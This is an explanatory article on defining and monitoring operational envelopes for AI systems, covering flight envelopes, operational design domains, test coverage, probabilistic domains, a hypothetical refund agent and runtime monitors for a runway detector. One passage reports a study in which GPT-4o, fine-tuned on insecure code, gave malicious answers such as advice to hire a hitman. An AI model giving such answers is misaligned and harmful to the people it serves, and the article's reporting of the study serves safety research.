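# Predictable AI behaviour within operational envelopes: limits, regression testing and baseline monitoring

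## What predictable behaviour within an operational envelope means

An AI system behaves predictably when the people who rely on it can say beforehand, with good reason, how it will behave. Nobody can do this for any system in all circumstances, so engineers specify the inputs, users and surroundings for which they built the system, the tasks it should do and the actions it may take. These conditions form its operational envelope only if there is evidence that the system works under them.

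The idea applies to systems that otherwise have little in common. Some are single-purpose components, such as a neural network that finds the runway in an aircraft's camera images. Others are language models, which generate text, and agents, which are language models that can call software tools to look things up or change things in the world.

### The aircraft flight envelope

The envelope metaphor comes from aviation. *Flight Maneuvers & Gusts*, a chapter of an aeronautics textbook from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, plots the envelope as a region on a graph of load factor against airspeed. Load factor is the wing's lift divided by the aircraft's weight, so it is 1 in level flight and 2 in a level turn banked at 60 degrees. The wing stalls beyond the slow edge of the region. The structure would bend permanently or break beyond the top and bottom edges, which are at about +2.5 and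 −1 for large airliners. The fast edge is the never-exceed speed.

These limits depend on one another. The stall speed at load factor *n* is √*n* times the stall speed in level flight, so an aircraft that stalls at 100 knots when flying level stalls at about 141 knots in a 60-degree bank. Whether 120 knots is safe therefore depends on how hard the aircraft is turning. The same is true of software, where conditions that are acceptable separately may be unacceptable in combination.

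The edge of the envelope is also where the evidence of safe operation ends. During a test programme, the flight envelope is the part of the design's range that test pilots have already flown successfully. An aircraft flying slightly above its never-exceed speed may come to no harm, but nobody has shown that it is safe at that speed.

### Envelopes for AI systems

Developers of automated driving adopted the idea as the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the specified operating conditions of a system or component. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed extending it to AI in general. Khlaaf notes that a car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may still be unfit for city streets or storms. Aviation regulators likewise approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and have no procedure for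 approving a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf objects that developers offer general-purpose models without any such boundary, and that the number of possible uses then makes the models' risks impossible to assess.

For agents, the envelope has to cover actions as well as conditions. An agent's envelope in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) includes the actions the agent may take, the subject areas it may reason about, the safety properties that must hold in every run and the regulations that bind its decisions.

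In an invented example, an online shop runs a refund agent that handles requests in English about orders less than 90 days old and may refund up to $200. It has three tools: one to look up an order, one to issue a refund and one to hand the conversation to a member of staff. The shop rents the language model from an outside provider and supplies the harness, which is the software around the model. The harness consists of the standing instructions (the system prompt), the tools, the memory handling and the default settings.

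A request in Spanish, a request about an order from 120 days ago and an otherwise ordinary request for a $250 refund all lie outside this envelope, so the agent should hand each of them to a human. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported and abstains or escalates to a person. Scoring every hand-over as a failure would reward the agent for guessing.

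### Three senses of predictability

People use "predictable" for three properties, and a system can have one of them without the others.

Repeatability is the simplest kind of predictability. A repeatable system, such as a pocket calculator, gives the same output every time it gets the same input. A known success rate is a weaker kind. If someone has measured how often a system gets an acceptable result on a certain kind of task, they can estimate well how often it will succeed over the next thousand cases, but not whether it will succeed on the next one. Bounded behaviour means that outputs, actions or the severity of failures stay within stated limits, even when nobody can foresee the exact output.

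Roulette has a known win rate and a bounded loss, even though spins are not repeatable and nobody can predict the next one. A European wheel has 37 pockets, so a bet on a single number wins one time in 37 over the long run, and the player never loses more than the stake.

The refund agent is in a similar position. Two customers who type the same complaint may get differently worded replies, and occasionally one gets a refund while the other is asked for a photograph. The shop can still learn from tests that the agent handles, say, 95 in 100 such complaints acceptably. It can also build the $200 limit into the refund tool, so that the tool rejects a larger amount whatever text the model generates. The shop doesn't need to know anything about the model to rely on this limit, but the limit gives rather little protection on its own. An agent that handles 500 conversations a day could wrongly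 refund $200 in each, a total of $100,000, without exceeding it, so the shop would also need a daily cap.

Repeatability does not guarantee accuracy or safety. A repeatable program that miscounts the 90 days will make the same mistake every time. For some tasks, nobody wants repeatability. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of a marketing speech, where the client hopes for something original and needs to foresee only that the text will follow the outline, contain nothing offensive and persuade its audience.

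The three properties come apart in measurements too. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of agent tasks, one of them a simulated customer-service desk that issues refunds and changes bookings. On the service desk, the newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones. Consistency, the degree to which repeated runs of one task give the same result, nevertheless stayed low for all of them, and smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones or more so. Wrong charges and refunds were the commonest violation for every model, which is a good reason to put a money limit in the payment tool and not only in the instructions. (Rabanser and colleagues reserve the word "predictability" for a narrower matter, whether a system's stated confidence matches its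 actual rate of success. The usual name for that match is calibration.)

A known success rate is also more useful the more finely it divides the cases. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six imaginary self-driving systems, each of which succeeds 62.5% of the time. One system's failures depend almost entirely on how winding the road is, and another's on how thick the fog is. Two others fail in no simple pattern, and perhaps in no pattern at all. Only some of the six allow a passenger to judge before setting out whether a trip will go well. An operator can exclude foggy days from the operational envelope of the system that fails in fog, which raises its success rate within the envelope well above 62.5%. An operator can't do this for a system whose failures follow no condition that anyone can observe beforehand.

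### Baseline, regression and drift

Any success rate depends on what counts as success, which for language models is seldom one exact string. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, defines the right result as a set of acceptable outcomes. The set might include a refund, a justified refusal and a hand-over. Song also says missing evidence must be kept separate from a negative finding. If the refund agent's order lookup times out, "there is no such order" is a wrong answer, even if it happens to be true.

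Suppose the shop now freezes one version of its agent, runs it on 400 saved requests and finds 380 acceptable outcomes. That record is a baseline, which is a measurement of a fixed version, on fixed inputs or over a fixed period, that people can compare later behaviour against. A regression is behaviour that was acceptable before a change and is worse after it. Averages can hide regressions. In a hypothetical example from Song, a release raises accuracy from 86% to 91% but adds a 4% regression on a compliance rule, such as the one against leaking personal data. An operator who checked only the overall score would approve this release and miss a good reason to reject it.

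Drift is change over time in the world around the system, and it can happen without any change to the agent. In data drift, the inputs change. After Christmas, for example, more requests come from people who received the item as a gift and have no order number. In concept drift, the right answers change. If the shop stops refunding sale items, a request that deserved a refund last week should now be refused.

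The shop can find it hard to tell drift from regression, because the provider may alter the rented model while the shop does nothing. According to Song, most changes in an agent's behaviour originate outside the team that owns the agent, from causes such as a retired model version, a revised policy or a change in a database's format. Song gives no count to support "most", though the examples are familiar.

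### Why learned systems need special treatment

In a conventional refund program, an auditor can read the line of code that rejects any amount over 200. DO-178C, the standard for software in civil aircraft, relies on this legibility, because developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and trace the code back to the requirements. A trained network has no such line, because its behaviour lies in numerical weights that a training procedure derived from examples. As Khlaaf puts it, the design of the model determines only how it learns and not what it will learn. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares aviation certification with AI governance, quotes an aviation report on neural networks: "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic." Nobody has even written a specification that covers everything people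 might ask of a general-purpose model, so the shop has to define the refund agent's envelope.

Language models add an element of chance. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws the less likely candidates. At zero, it always picks the most likely one. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, ran each task five times and still found variation, which they attributed to the hardware and the servers. Computers round their sums, so the total depends slightly on the order of addition, and that order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one is picked, and the rest of the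 text may then differ too. A runway detector normally has no such random draw, but it is uncertain how it will behave on images unlike any that its builders tested.

A small change to a learned system can also alter its behaviour in areas unrelated to the change. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers all contained security flaws. As expected, the new model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, it also gave malicious answers, such as advice to hire a hitman, 20% of the time, whereas the original model gave none. Models trained in much the same way on secure code did not behave like this, nor did models trained on the same flawed code when the user in the examples had explicitly asked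 for the flaws.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports a pre-registered survey in which experts failed to predict the result. The training data were deliberately bad, so the experiment does not measure how likely a business's harmless adjustment is to misfire. It does show that after a change to one task, testing only that task is not enough.

The comparison with aircraft works less well here. Regulators require an airframe to withstand at least 150% of the greatest load its operators expect to put on it, and engineers check this by loading a complete airframe on a ground rig. This margin makes sense because load is a single quantity that rises smoothly. There is no agreed scale for measuring how far a customer's message goes beyond those in an AI system's tests, so a 50% margin has no clear meaning.

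### The working cycle

In practice, keeping a system predictable is a loop of six steps.

1. Specify the envelope. The shop writes down the language, the age of orders, the refund limit, the tools and what counts as a failure.
2. Test inside it, with particular attention to the edges: an order 89 days old, a refund of exactly $200, an order lookup that times out.
3. Record a baseline, together with everything needed to reproduce it. That includes the harness, the scoring rules and, where the provider offers one, a pinned version of the model, which is a dated identifier that the provider undertakes not to point at a newer model.
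4. Enforce the limits while the system runs. Many modern airliners carry software that stops the pilot's commands from taking the aircraft past its limits. The equivalent for AI is a runtime monitor, a component that checks inputs, internal states or outputs and can trigger a fallback, meaning some simpler or safer behaviour. For the refund agent the fallback is a member of staff.
5. Watch for departures by comparing live behaviour with the baseline.
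6. Retest after each change to the model, the instructions, the tools or the shop's own policy, using a regression suite, a fixed set of test cases and scoring rules. If the change moved the envelope itself, start again from the first step.

The steps repeat because the evidence goes out of date. Pan and colleagues say that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, an operational envelope and documented evidence. They count the evidence only while the conditions it was gathered under remain materially unchanged. When a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow changes, they want the operator to document the change and retest whatever it affects.

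Live monitoring is needed even when nobody has changed anything. Tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce real use, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST. The report drew on three workshops and 87 papers, and found practitioners still asking how to establish a baseline, how far behaviour may deviate from it before someone has to act, and how to tell when a model has gone stale.

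## Defining the operational envelope

Defining an envelope means choosing which conditions to name, setting limits for each and showing that the system works within them. Most methods for this come from automated driving and aviation, where the conditions are largely physical quantities such as speed and rainfall. These methods only partly apply to language models.

### From roads to aircraft

SAE International (2021), an association of vehicle engineers, gives the usual definition of an ODD in its standard J3016, as the set of operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed a driving system. An ODD can restrict the weather, place and time of day, and require or rule out particular kinds of road and traffic. SAE's examples include a driverless truck that takes parts from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away. Its ODD is daytime operation within the port and on the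 roads of that route.

A usable limit sometimes needs a duration as well as a value, because a brief departure need not count as leaving the ODD. SAE describes a highway system that requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the system steers by other means, such as its digital map or the vehicle ahead, until they reappear. When the lines vanish again for longer, it prompts the human to take over.

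The international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), sorts the conditions in an operational design domain (ODD) into three groups. Scenery covers roads, junctions, signs and other things that stay in place. Environmental conditions cover weather, dust, light and data connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. Engineers write statements that include a condition, exclude it or make it depend on another. An ODD might include motorways, exclude snowfall and allow speeds above 80 km/h only on a dry surface.

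ISO also separates the ODD, which describes the vehicle, from the target operational domain, which describes the place where someone wants to use it. If a car's ODD excludes snow but its target domain is a city with snowy winters, the operator has to plan for the difference. ISO concedes that no practical ODD definition will cover everything a vehicle encounters, so designers must also give the vehicle a fallback for when it leaves its ODD.

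In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) bases its draft guidance on a concept of operations, an operational domain for the whole system and a separate operational design domain (ODD) for the part that uses machine learning. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) points out that EASA does not explain how to write these. The paper proposes a tabular format and applies it to pyCASX, a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks. The resulting ODD was more detailed than others for the same task.

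The aviation ODD also has a different source. Road engineers mostly build theirs from driving scenarios. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) starts with the aircraft's operational domain and allocates part of it to each subsystem, then to the machine-learning component, and finally to the model. (The component is the model plus the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs.) The model's ODD can be smaller than the component's, for instance if there are too few data for some conditions. It can also be larger than the whole system's operational domain, to leave some margin.

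### Parameters, ranges and distributions

Kaakai and colleagues sort the parameters of an ODD into three groups. Environmental parameters describe conditions outside the aircraft, such as air temperature, wind or the brightness of a camera's view. Operational parameters describe the aircraft itself, such as its altitude, speed and pitch angle. System-health parameters cover the faults the system must tolerate, such as a failed sensor or a damaged control surface. Each parameter has a range of allowed values and, where it matters, a distribution of how often each value occurs. Together the ranges form a box with one dimension per parameter, but the ODD is often only part of that box because some combinations are impossible or unsafe.

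How much detail to include in the ODD is a matter of judgement. Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York, compares several published lists of driving conditions, one of which classifies cloud cover. Hawkins suggests starting with broad categories, then checking for each condition whether more detail makes a difference to the vehicle. For example, if cameras work badly in bright, slanting sunlight, "daytime" is too crude and the ODD should describe the lighting.

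### A take-off example

Kaakai and colleagues illustrate this with a machine-learning component that an aircraft uses only during take-off. Its ODD has two parameters, speed from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 (40% of the speed of sound) and altitude from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. There are too few recorded take-offs from below sea level to train a model on, so the model's own ODD starts at 0 feet. Another part of the component or aircraft has to handle take-offs from lower airfields.

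After the component enters service, the upper speed limit of Mach 0.4 turns out to be too low for some heavy aircraft, such as those carrying cargo, which often exceed it during take-off. Either the designers meant to exclude cargo aircraft, or they missed a requirement and the limit should be Mach 0.5. If they raise the limit, the developers would also need data and tests for speeds between Mach 0.4 and 0.5, because changing the document provides no evidence of how the model behaves in that range.

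The example also lets Kaakai and colleagues name the kinds of data that a model can meet.

| Kind of data | Meaning | Take-off example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data from the interior of the ODD | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | One parameter is at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft, for the model |
| Corner case | Two or more parameters are at their limits together | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft, for the model |
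| Outlier | The data lie outside the ODD | Mach 0.5 at 5,000 ft |
| Inlier | An error has moved bad data into the ODD | 20,000 ft, wrongly scaled to 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | The data look normal only because the ODD lacks a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air |

Whether an input is a corner case or an outlier depends on whether the ODD is the component's or the model's. A take-off at Mach 0.4 from −1,300 feet is a corner case for the component, which must handle it, but an outlier for the model, which should never receive it. Some corners are also impossible. Kaakai and colleagues count an aircraft on a runway at 15,000 feet as an outlier because no runway is that high.

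Novelty data are the most troublesome. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed corresponds to a lower Mach number on a hot day. An ODD defined only by speed and altitude does not account for temperature. In the example, the model receives Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet, which is within both ranges, and gives the response that would suit Mach 0.225.

A monitor that checks inputs against the ODD cannot catch this. If the developers had known to measure temperature, it would already be a parameter and the data would no longer be novel. Sometimes a monitor can catch the consequence, when the model's output leaves its permitted range. Otherwise the main protection is to work harder at finding the relevant parameters beforehand. (For inliers there is a better remedy, which is to compare readings from independent sources.)

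### Deriving an envelope from data

Experts can often easily give the range of a single parameter, but find it much harder to say how parameters constrain one another, especially when that depends on something as complicated as weather. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) therefore derive the ODD from records of past operation.

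Their method treats each recorded state as a point and puts a smooth bump, called a kernel, around it. The kernel's height is 1 at the recorded point and falls towards 0 with distance. It is about 0.61 at one kernel width away and 0.14 at two. The heights at a new point *x* combine into a single affinity score:

α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) × (1 − α₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − α_N(*x*))

If two kernels have heights of 0.6 and 0.5 at some point and the rest are negligible, the affinity there is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A point belongs to the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, the developer chooses what share of valid states may be wrongly excluded, and the method computes the threshold that gives this share on held-out recorded states.

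The method also sets the kernel widths from the data. Where records are dense, the kernels are wide enough to merge into a continuous region. Isolated records get much narrower kernels. If the developer also has examples of conditions that must stay outside the envelope, the method shrinks the most influential kernels until the affinity at every such example is below a set maximum.

Christensen and colleagues tested this on simplified versions of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. They used 622,110 recorded states for the part that gives vertical advice and 385,925 for the horizontal part. The true ODD was known in both cases, so they could check each derived ODD against a million sample points.

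More than 99% of the points that the method placed inside the ODD were inside it. If the method had accepted every point, only 79% would have been inside for the vertical part and 74% for the horizontal part. However, with the threshold set to exclude about 10% of valid recorded states, the derived ODD contained only 59% of the valid vertical sample points and 46% of the valid horizontal ones, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the true ODD.

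A simpler method is to draw the tightest convex shape around all the records, but this does badly when the data have a hole. In another test, Christensen and colleagues removed one region from the vertical data. The convex shape wrongly accepted 54.7% of the test points from that region, compared with 4.2% for the kernel method. The kernel method's rate fell to 0.55% when it was given points from the region as examples to exclude.

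Christensen and colleagues make clear that the derived ODD shows where data are plentiful, not where operation is safe. If pilots regularly flew in a dangerous condition, the ODD will include it. The team did not test what happens when operation drifts away from the recorded conditions or when some records are mislabelled. Sparse data also make the ODD harder to derive accurately. In an artificial five-dimensional test with a fixed threshold, the derived region and the true one shared at most 2.9% of their combined volume at the default kernel widths, and up to 59% with narrower kernels.

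### Covering many dimensions

Once an ODD exists, developers have to show that their tests cover it. In its guidance, EASA asks for test data that are complete (they reach every part of the ODD) and representative (they follow the distribution specified in the ODD). Completeness rapidly becomes harder to achieve as the number of parameters grows.

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) divides the range of each of the five inputs to the vertical collision-avoidance system into bins. There are 100 bins for the other aircraft's relative altitude, 32 for each aircraft's rate of climb or descent, 60 for the seconds left until the closest approach and 9 for the system's previous advice. This gives 55,296,000 combinations.

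Two simplifications bring the number down to 192,000. Stefani and colleagues put all nine kinds of previous advice into one bin, since they were interested in the geometry of the encounter. They also used a single bin for the other aircraft's rate of climb, because that aircraft flew level in all their scenarios.

Limits on how fast aircraft can climb or descend rule out more combinations. An aircraft limited to 3,200 feet a minute covers at most 533 feet in ten seconds. They count anything within 100 feet as a near collision, so with ten seconds left, another aircraft more than 633 feet above or below poses no threat. They also removed encounters in which the two aircraft are already moving apart vertically. That left 76,416 combinations, 60% fewer.

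The 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations covered 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations on this list, or 2.62%. Nobody had designed those simulations for coverage, so the low figure is not a failing, but it shows that even a large data set may cover little of an ODD. Developers can use the list of missing combinations to create new test scenarios.

The physical constraints are the most convincing part of the argument, because they remove only encounters that cannot become dangerous. The two simplifications remove far more and deserve more suspicion. Testing all 76,416 combinations would establish nothing about encounters in which the other aircraft climbs or descends, and could miss a fault that appears only after one particular piece of previous advice.

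A bin counts as covered once one scenario falls within it, even if the system behaved incorrectly in that scenario. Stefani and colleagues therefore treat coverage as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

### Adding probabilities

Coverage gives every combination the same weight, however rare, so it doesn't help a customer who wants to know how often the system will fail. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. The developer has promised 90% accuracy in Germany. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there is 90.7%. The second tester would therefore have rejected a system that meets the promised accuracy.

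Wiesbrock addresses this by attaching probabilities to the ODD. The method starts with an ontology, a structured list of the things that can occur and their properties. The ontology divides all possible situations into classes, each with a probability. If 3/7 of the animals are dogs and a third of dogs are black, the class "black dog" has a probability of 1/7. A railway line has too many classes for anyone to write down every probability, so the modeller specifies how often each property occurs by itself and describes the main dependencies, such as warmer weather in summer. An algorithm then computes the rest.

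Testers can then draw test cases at random according to the probabilities and calculate how many they need. To estimate a small failure rate *p* to within ±*d* with 95% confidence, they need about (1.96/*d*)² × *p* cases. The refund shop found 20 failures in 400 saved requests, a rate of 5%. If the requests are a fair sample, the true rate is between roughly 3% and 7%. Narrowing that to ±1 percentage point would take about 1,900 requests. Wiesbrock also mentions a requirement that a train detect people on the track 99.9999% of the time. Measuring a failure rate of one in a million to within half that rate would take about 15 million cases, so Wiesbrock suggests combining the method with simulation.

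Testers can still use old test results by sorting them into the classes and reweighting them. Either tester's results for the cats and dogs would then give 90.7%, although the first tester's result for dogs would be based on only 100 of them.

An average can still hide a failure that matters. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a train is allowed to miss a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. It misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average just about meets the requirement, but the system misses dark-skinned people twice as often as the requirement allows. The probabilities make it possible to state and test the requirement for each group separately.

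All of this depends on the probabilities being right. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, recommend taking them from real-world data if possible, then reference simulations, then a physically reasonable assumption, and only then expert opinion. To compare a data set with the intended distribution, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D = Σ *P* log(*P*/*Q*), where *P* is the intended share of each class and *Q* is its share in the data. A perfect match gives 0. They call a value below 0.05 excellent and 0.5 or more a fail, though EASA has set no such limits. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.36 for the tester with 900 cats, which they would call poor, and 0.68 for the tester with 900 dogs.

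An operator of a safety-critical system needs both random sampling and coverage testing. Random sampling measures how often the system fails in ordinary use, but it will rarely produce an unusual and dangerous combination of conditions. Coverage testing finds such combinations but doesn't measure the failure rate. Wiesbrock's view that tests which merely cover combinations are invalid for AI therefore seems too strong.

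### Two objections

A fundamental objection to defining an operational envelope is that developers often use machine learning because nobody can fully specify the task. If they could say exactly what a pedestrian looks like, they would not need to train a network on examples. It then seems odd to ask them for a complete specification of the operating conditions.

An envelope describes when the system should work, not how. "Daylight, dry road, below 50 km/h" is a meaningful limit even if nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Wiesbrock proposes using the probabilistic operational design domain (ODD) as the requirements document. The customer states which situations occur, how often, and what success rate is acceptable, and a tester can check the system against those requirements without a rule for each individual case.

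This does not make the list of conditions complete. Hawkins says none of the published lists comes with a guarantee of completeness, and advises developers to keep revising the ODD during the system's life. Kaakai and colleagues also want developers to study the outliers that turn up in service, as with the cargo aircraft. These are good practices, but they find a gap after the system has encountered it, so the objection still largely holds for hazards that can kill someone the first time they occur.

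Ryan and McDermid point out in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that people describe conditions in human terms, such as fog or rain, whereas a network responds to patterns in arrays of numbers. Conditions that are hard for people may therefore be easy for the network, and vice versa. They show an image-recognition network that labelled street art on a building as a bus, an error nobody could have predicted from a list of weather and road types. They fear that a long and careful ODD will give false confidence to the people who write it.

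They propose to examine the trained model to find where it works, and then to manage the gaps between that region and the written ODD. They admit they do not know how feasible this is. Someone would have to translate the model's internal patterns into conditions that a safety engineer can use, and each retraining might change those conditions.

Wiesbrock's method partly answers this objection by having the modeller keep dividing the classes until the failure rate is about the same throughout each one. If a classifier fails on some foggy images and not on others, "fog" is too coarse a class, and the modeller should look for what distinguishes the images that cause failures. Wiesbrock concedes that nobody can do this systematically for a realistic system. Stefani and colleagues also accept that covering the inputs does not cover the model's internal representation of them, and they regard the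 two kinds of coverage as complementary.

A written ODD is not enough, but dropping the human description would be a mistake because operators can only act on conditions they can recognise. They can see fog and follow a rule against driving in it, but they would need software to detect prohibited activation patterns.

### An envelope for a language-model system

Khlaaf proposes headings for AI systems in general: the application, the people involved, the points where harm can enter (such as training data or an interface), protected characteristics such as race or disability, and the assets at risk. Each intended use of a general-purpose model would need its own assessment. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025) adds data sources, location, type of user interaction and technical constraints such as response time.

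For the refund agent, an envelope along these lines might look as follows. The new figures are as invented as the shop.

| Condition | Limit | Can ordinary software check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Refund requests about one order | No, someone or something must interpret the request |
| User | The customer who placed the order | In part, by checking the login |
| Language | English | Mostly, with errors on short or mixed messages |
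| Order age | Less than 90 days since delivery | Yes |
| Amount | Up to $200 per order and $2,000 a day in total | Yes |
| Evidence | A photograph of the damage for refunds above $100 | In part, by checking that there is an image |
| Context length | Up to 8,000 tokens (words or word fragments) | Yes |
| Tools | Order lookup, refund, hand-over to staff | Yes |
| Permissions | Read this customer's orders, refund only to the original card | Yes |
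| System health | Order database responding, pinned model version in use | Yes |

Context length is the amount of text the model processes at once, including the instructions, the conversation and the order records. The limit is 8,000 tokens because the shop tested nothing longer, though the model may well accept far more.

The wording has to be exact even where the check is easy. "Less than 90 days old" could mean days since purchase or days since delivery, and the shop has to specify which time zone applies. A request for exactly $200 on the last permitted day is then what Kaakai and colleagues call a corner case, and the test set should include it. A $1,500 order recorded in the database as $150 because of a misplaced decimal point is an inlier.

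New kinds of cases can arise just as easily. If the shop starts listing goods from outside sellers, who have their own rules for returns, a request about one of those items can satisfy every row of the table and still get the wrong answer, because the table has no row for the seller.

Coverage is a problem even for a system this small. Four bins for the order's age, four for the amount, six for the reason, three for the context length and three for the state of the database give 864 combinations. The shop's 400 saved requests would cover fewer than half of these even if each fell in a different combination.

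Code outside the model can check and enforce the rows for which the harness already holds a number, a date or an identifier, such as the $200 limit in the refund tool. The other rows depend on what a message means. Software can confirm that a customer has attached an image, but it is harder to confirm that the image shows this item or that the damage is real. Software also cannot reliably tell whether a message contains an attempt to manipulate the agent.

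A message written in a regional dialect or by someone still learning English also passes the check for "English", but the agent may handle it worse than the messages in the test set. This is a small example of Ryan and McDermid's objection, and a reason to measure results separately for different groups of customers, as in Wiesbrock's railway example.

The shop could use a second model to judge whether a message is within the envelope. That helps, but the second model also makes mistakes, and someone has to specify and test the conditions under which it works. Christensen and colleagues left learned detectors out of their method because such a detector would need its own ODD.

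It takes less work to turn questions about meaning into fields that software can check. If customers choose the order and the reason for the refund from a menu before they type anything, the harness doesn't have to infer either from their text. Some customers will choose the wrong reason, so the shop still needs a person to read a sample of conversations.

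## Keeping a deployed system inside its envelope

The refund shop needs runtime monitors and a fallback as well as its table of limits, because the table does not restrain the agent by itself. The operator of a runway detector or a fleet of driverless taxis needs them too, though a suitable fallback is different for each.

### Three kinds of runtime monitor

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts runtime monitors by the inputs they are meant to detect.

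An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether operating conditions are within the specified domain. It applies fixed rules to readings such as position and speed, so engineers can verify it much like ordinary software. These readings often come from sensors other than the one that feeds the model.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checks whether an input resembles the training data. Because nobody can define exactly what it means for an image to resemble that data, developers usually derive the normal range statistically from the training set.

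An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor looks for inputs that the model will get wrong. It checks the model's internal values or output for warning signs, such as a low confidence score or a detected runway that jumps across the picture between frames.

Suppose a runway detector's ODD allows a bank angle of up to 10 degrees during approach, and the aircraft is banked at 15. An ODD monitor that reads the bank angle will reject the image, even if it looks ordinary and the model's confidence is high. If the aircraft's position and bank angle are normal but there is frost on the lens, an OOD monitor is needed to detect the unusual image. The model can also mistake a road for the runway in a clear image from a normal approach, and only an OMS monitor has much chance of catching that error.

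An OMS monitor targets errors, which matter most, but it can't replace the other two monitors. It depends on signals from the network it is checking, and whatever disturbs the network can disturb those signals too. An OOD monitor can't replace an OMS monitor, because models often handle unfamiliar inputs correctly and fail on familiar ones.

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues tested one simple monitor of each kind on a small object-detection network, YOLOv5-n, that finds runways in synthetic aerial images. Only 64% of the 12,212 available training images were inside the ODD, so the researchers discarded the rest. They trained the network on 6,410 images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways.

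The ODD monitor checked six numbers: the distance to the runway, two angles describing the approach path, and the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw. The OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are), and rejected any image with a value that was extreme compared with the training set. For the OMS monitor, the team recorded the values in the network's last layer whenever the network correctly detected a runway in a training image, and enclosed clusters of these values in boxes. The monitor rejected detections whose values fell outside the boxes.

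The network's output for an image counted as correct only if it reported the runway and nothing else, and the area shared by the predicted and true rectangles was at least 70% of the area they covered together. In the results below, the first three columns are shares of all test images, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Monitors | Wrong and rejected (safety gain) | Wrong but accepted (residual hazard) | Right but rejected (availability cost) | Images accepted | Error rate among accepted images |
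|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 100% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 79.5% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 80.9% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 89.4% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 72.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 59.2% | 17.7% |

With all three monitors, the share of images with an undetected error fell from 20.2% to 10.5%, a 48% reduction. However, the monitors rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have removed 41% of the errors. Only the OMS monitor did clearly better than chance, catching 20% of the errors while rejecting 11% of the images.

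The comparison is somewhat unfair because the ODD monitor is not designed to predict errors. There is no evidence that the network works outside the ODD, so the monitor should reject an image from outside it even if the network's output happens to be correct. The monitors were also deliberately simple. Dario and colleagues conclude that the combined system rejects too many images for safety-critical use.

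In a second test, they degraded the images with fog, blur, noise or excess brightness. The ODD required clear weather, but the data included no weather readings, so the ODD monitor could not have detected these changes. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The OOD monitor rejected every image, while the OMS monitor caught errors on only 4.7%. Under medium frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the two monitors together missed errors on 27.5%.

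### Abstention

The simplest fallback after a rejection is to give no answer, which is called abstention. Its effect is measured by coverage, the share of cases the system still answers, and risk, the error rate among those answers. These are the last two columns of the table. A developer can usually lower risk by making a threshold stricter, such as the minimum confidence score for answering, but this also lowers coverage.

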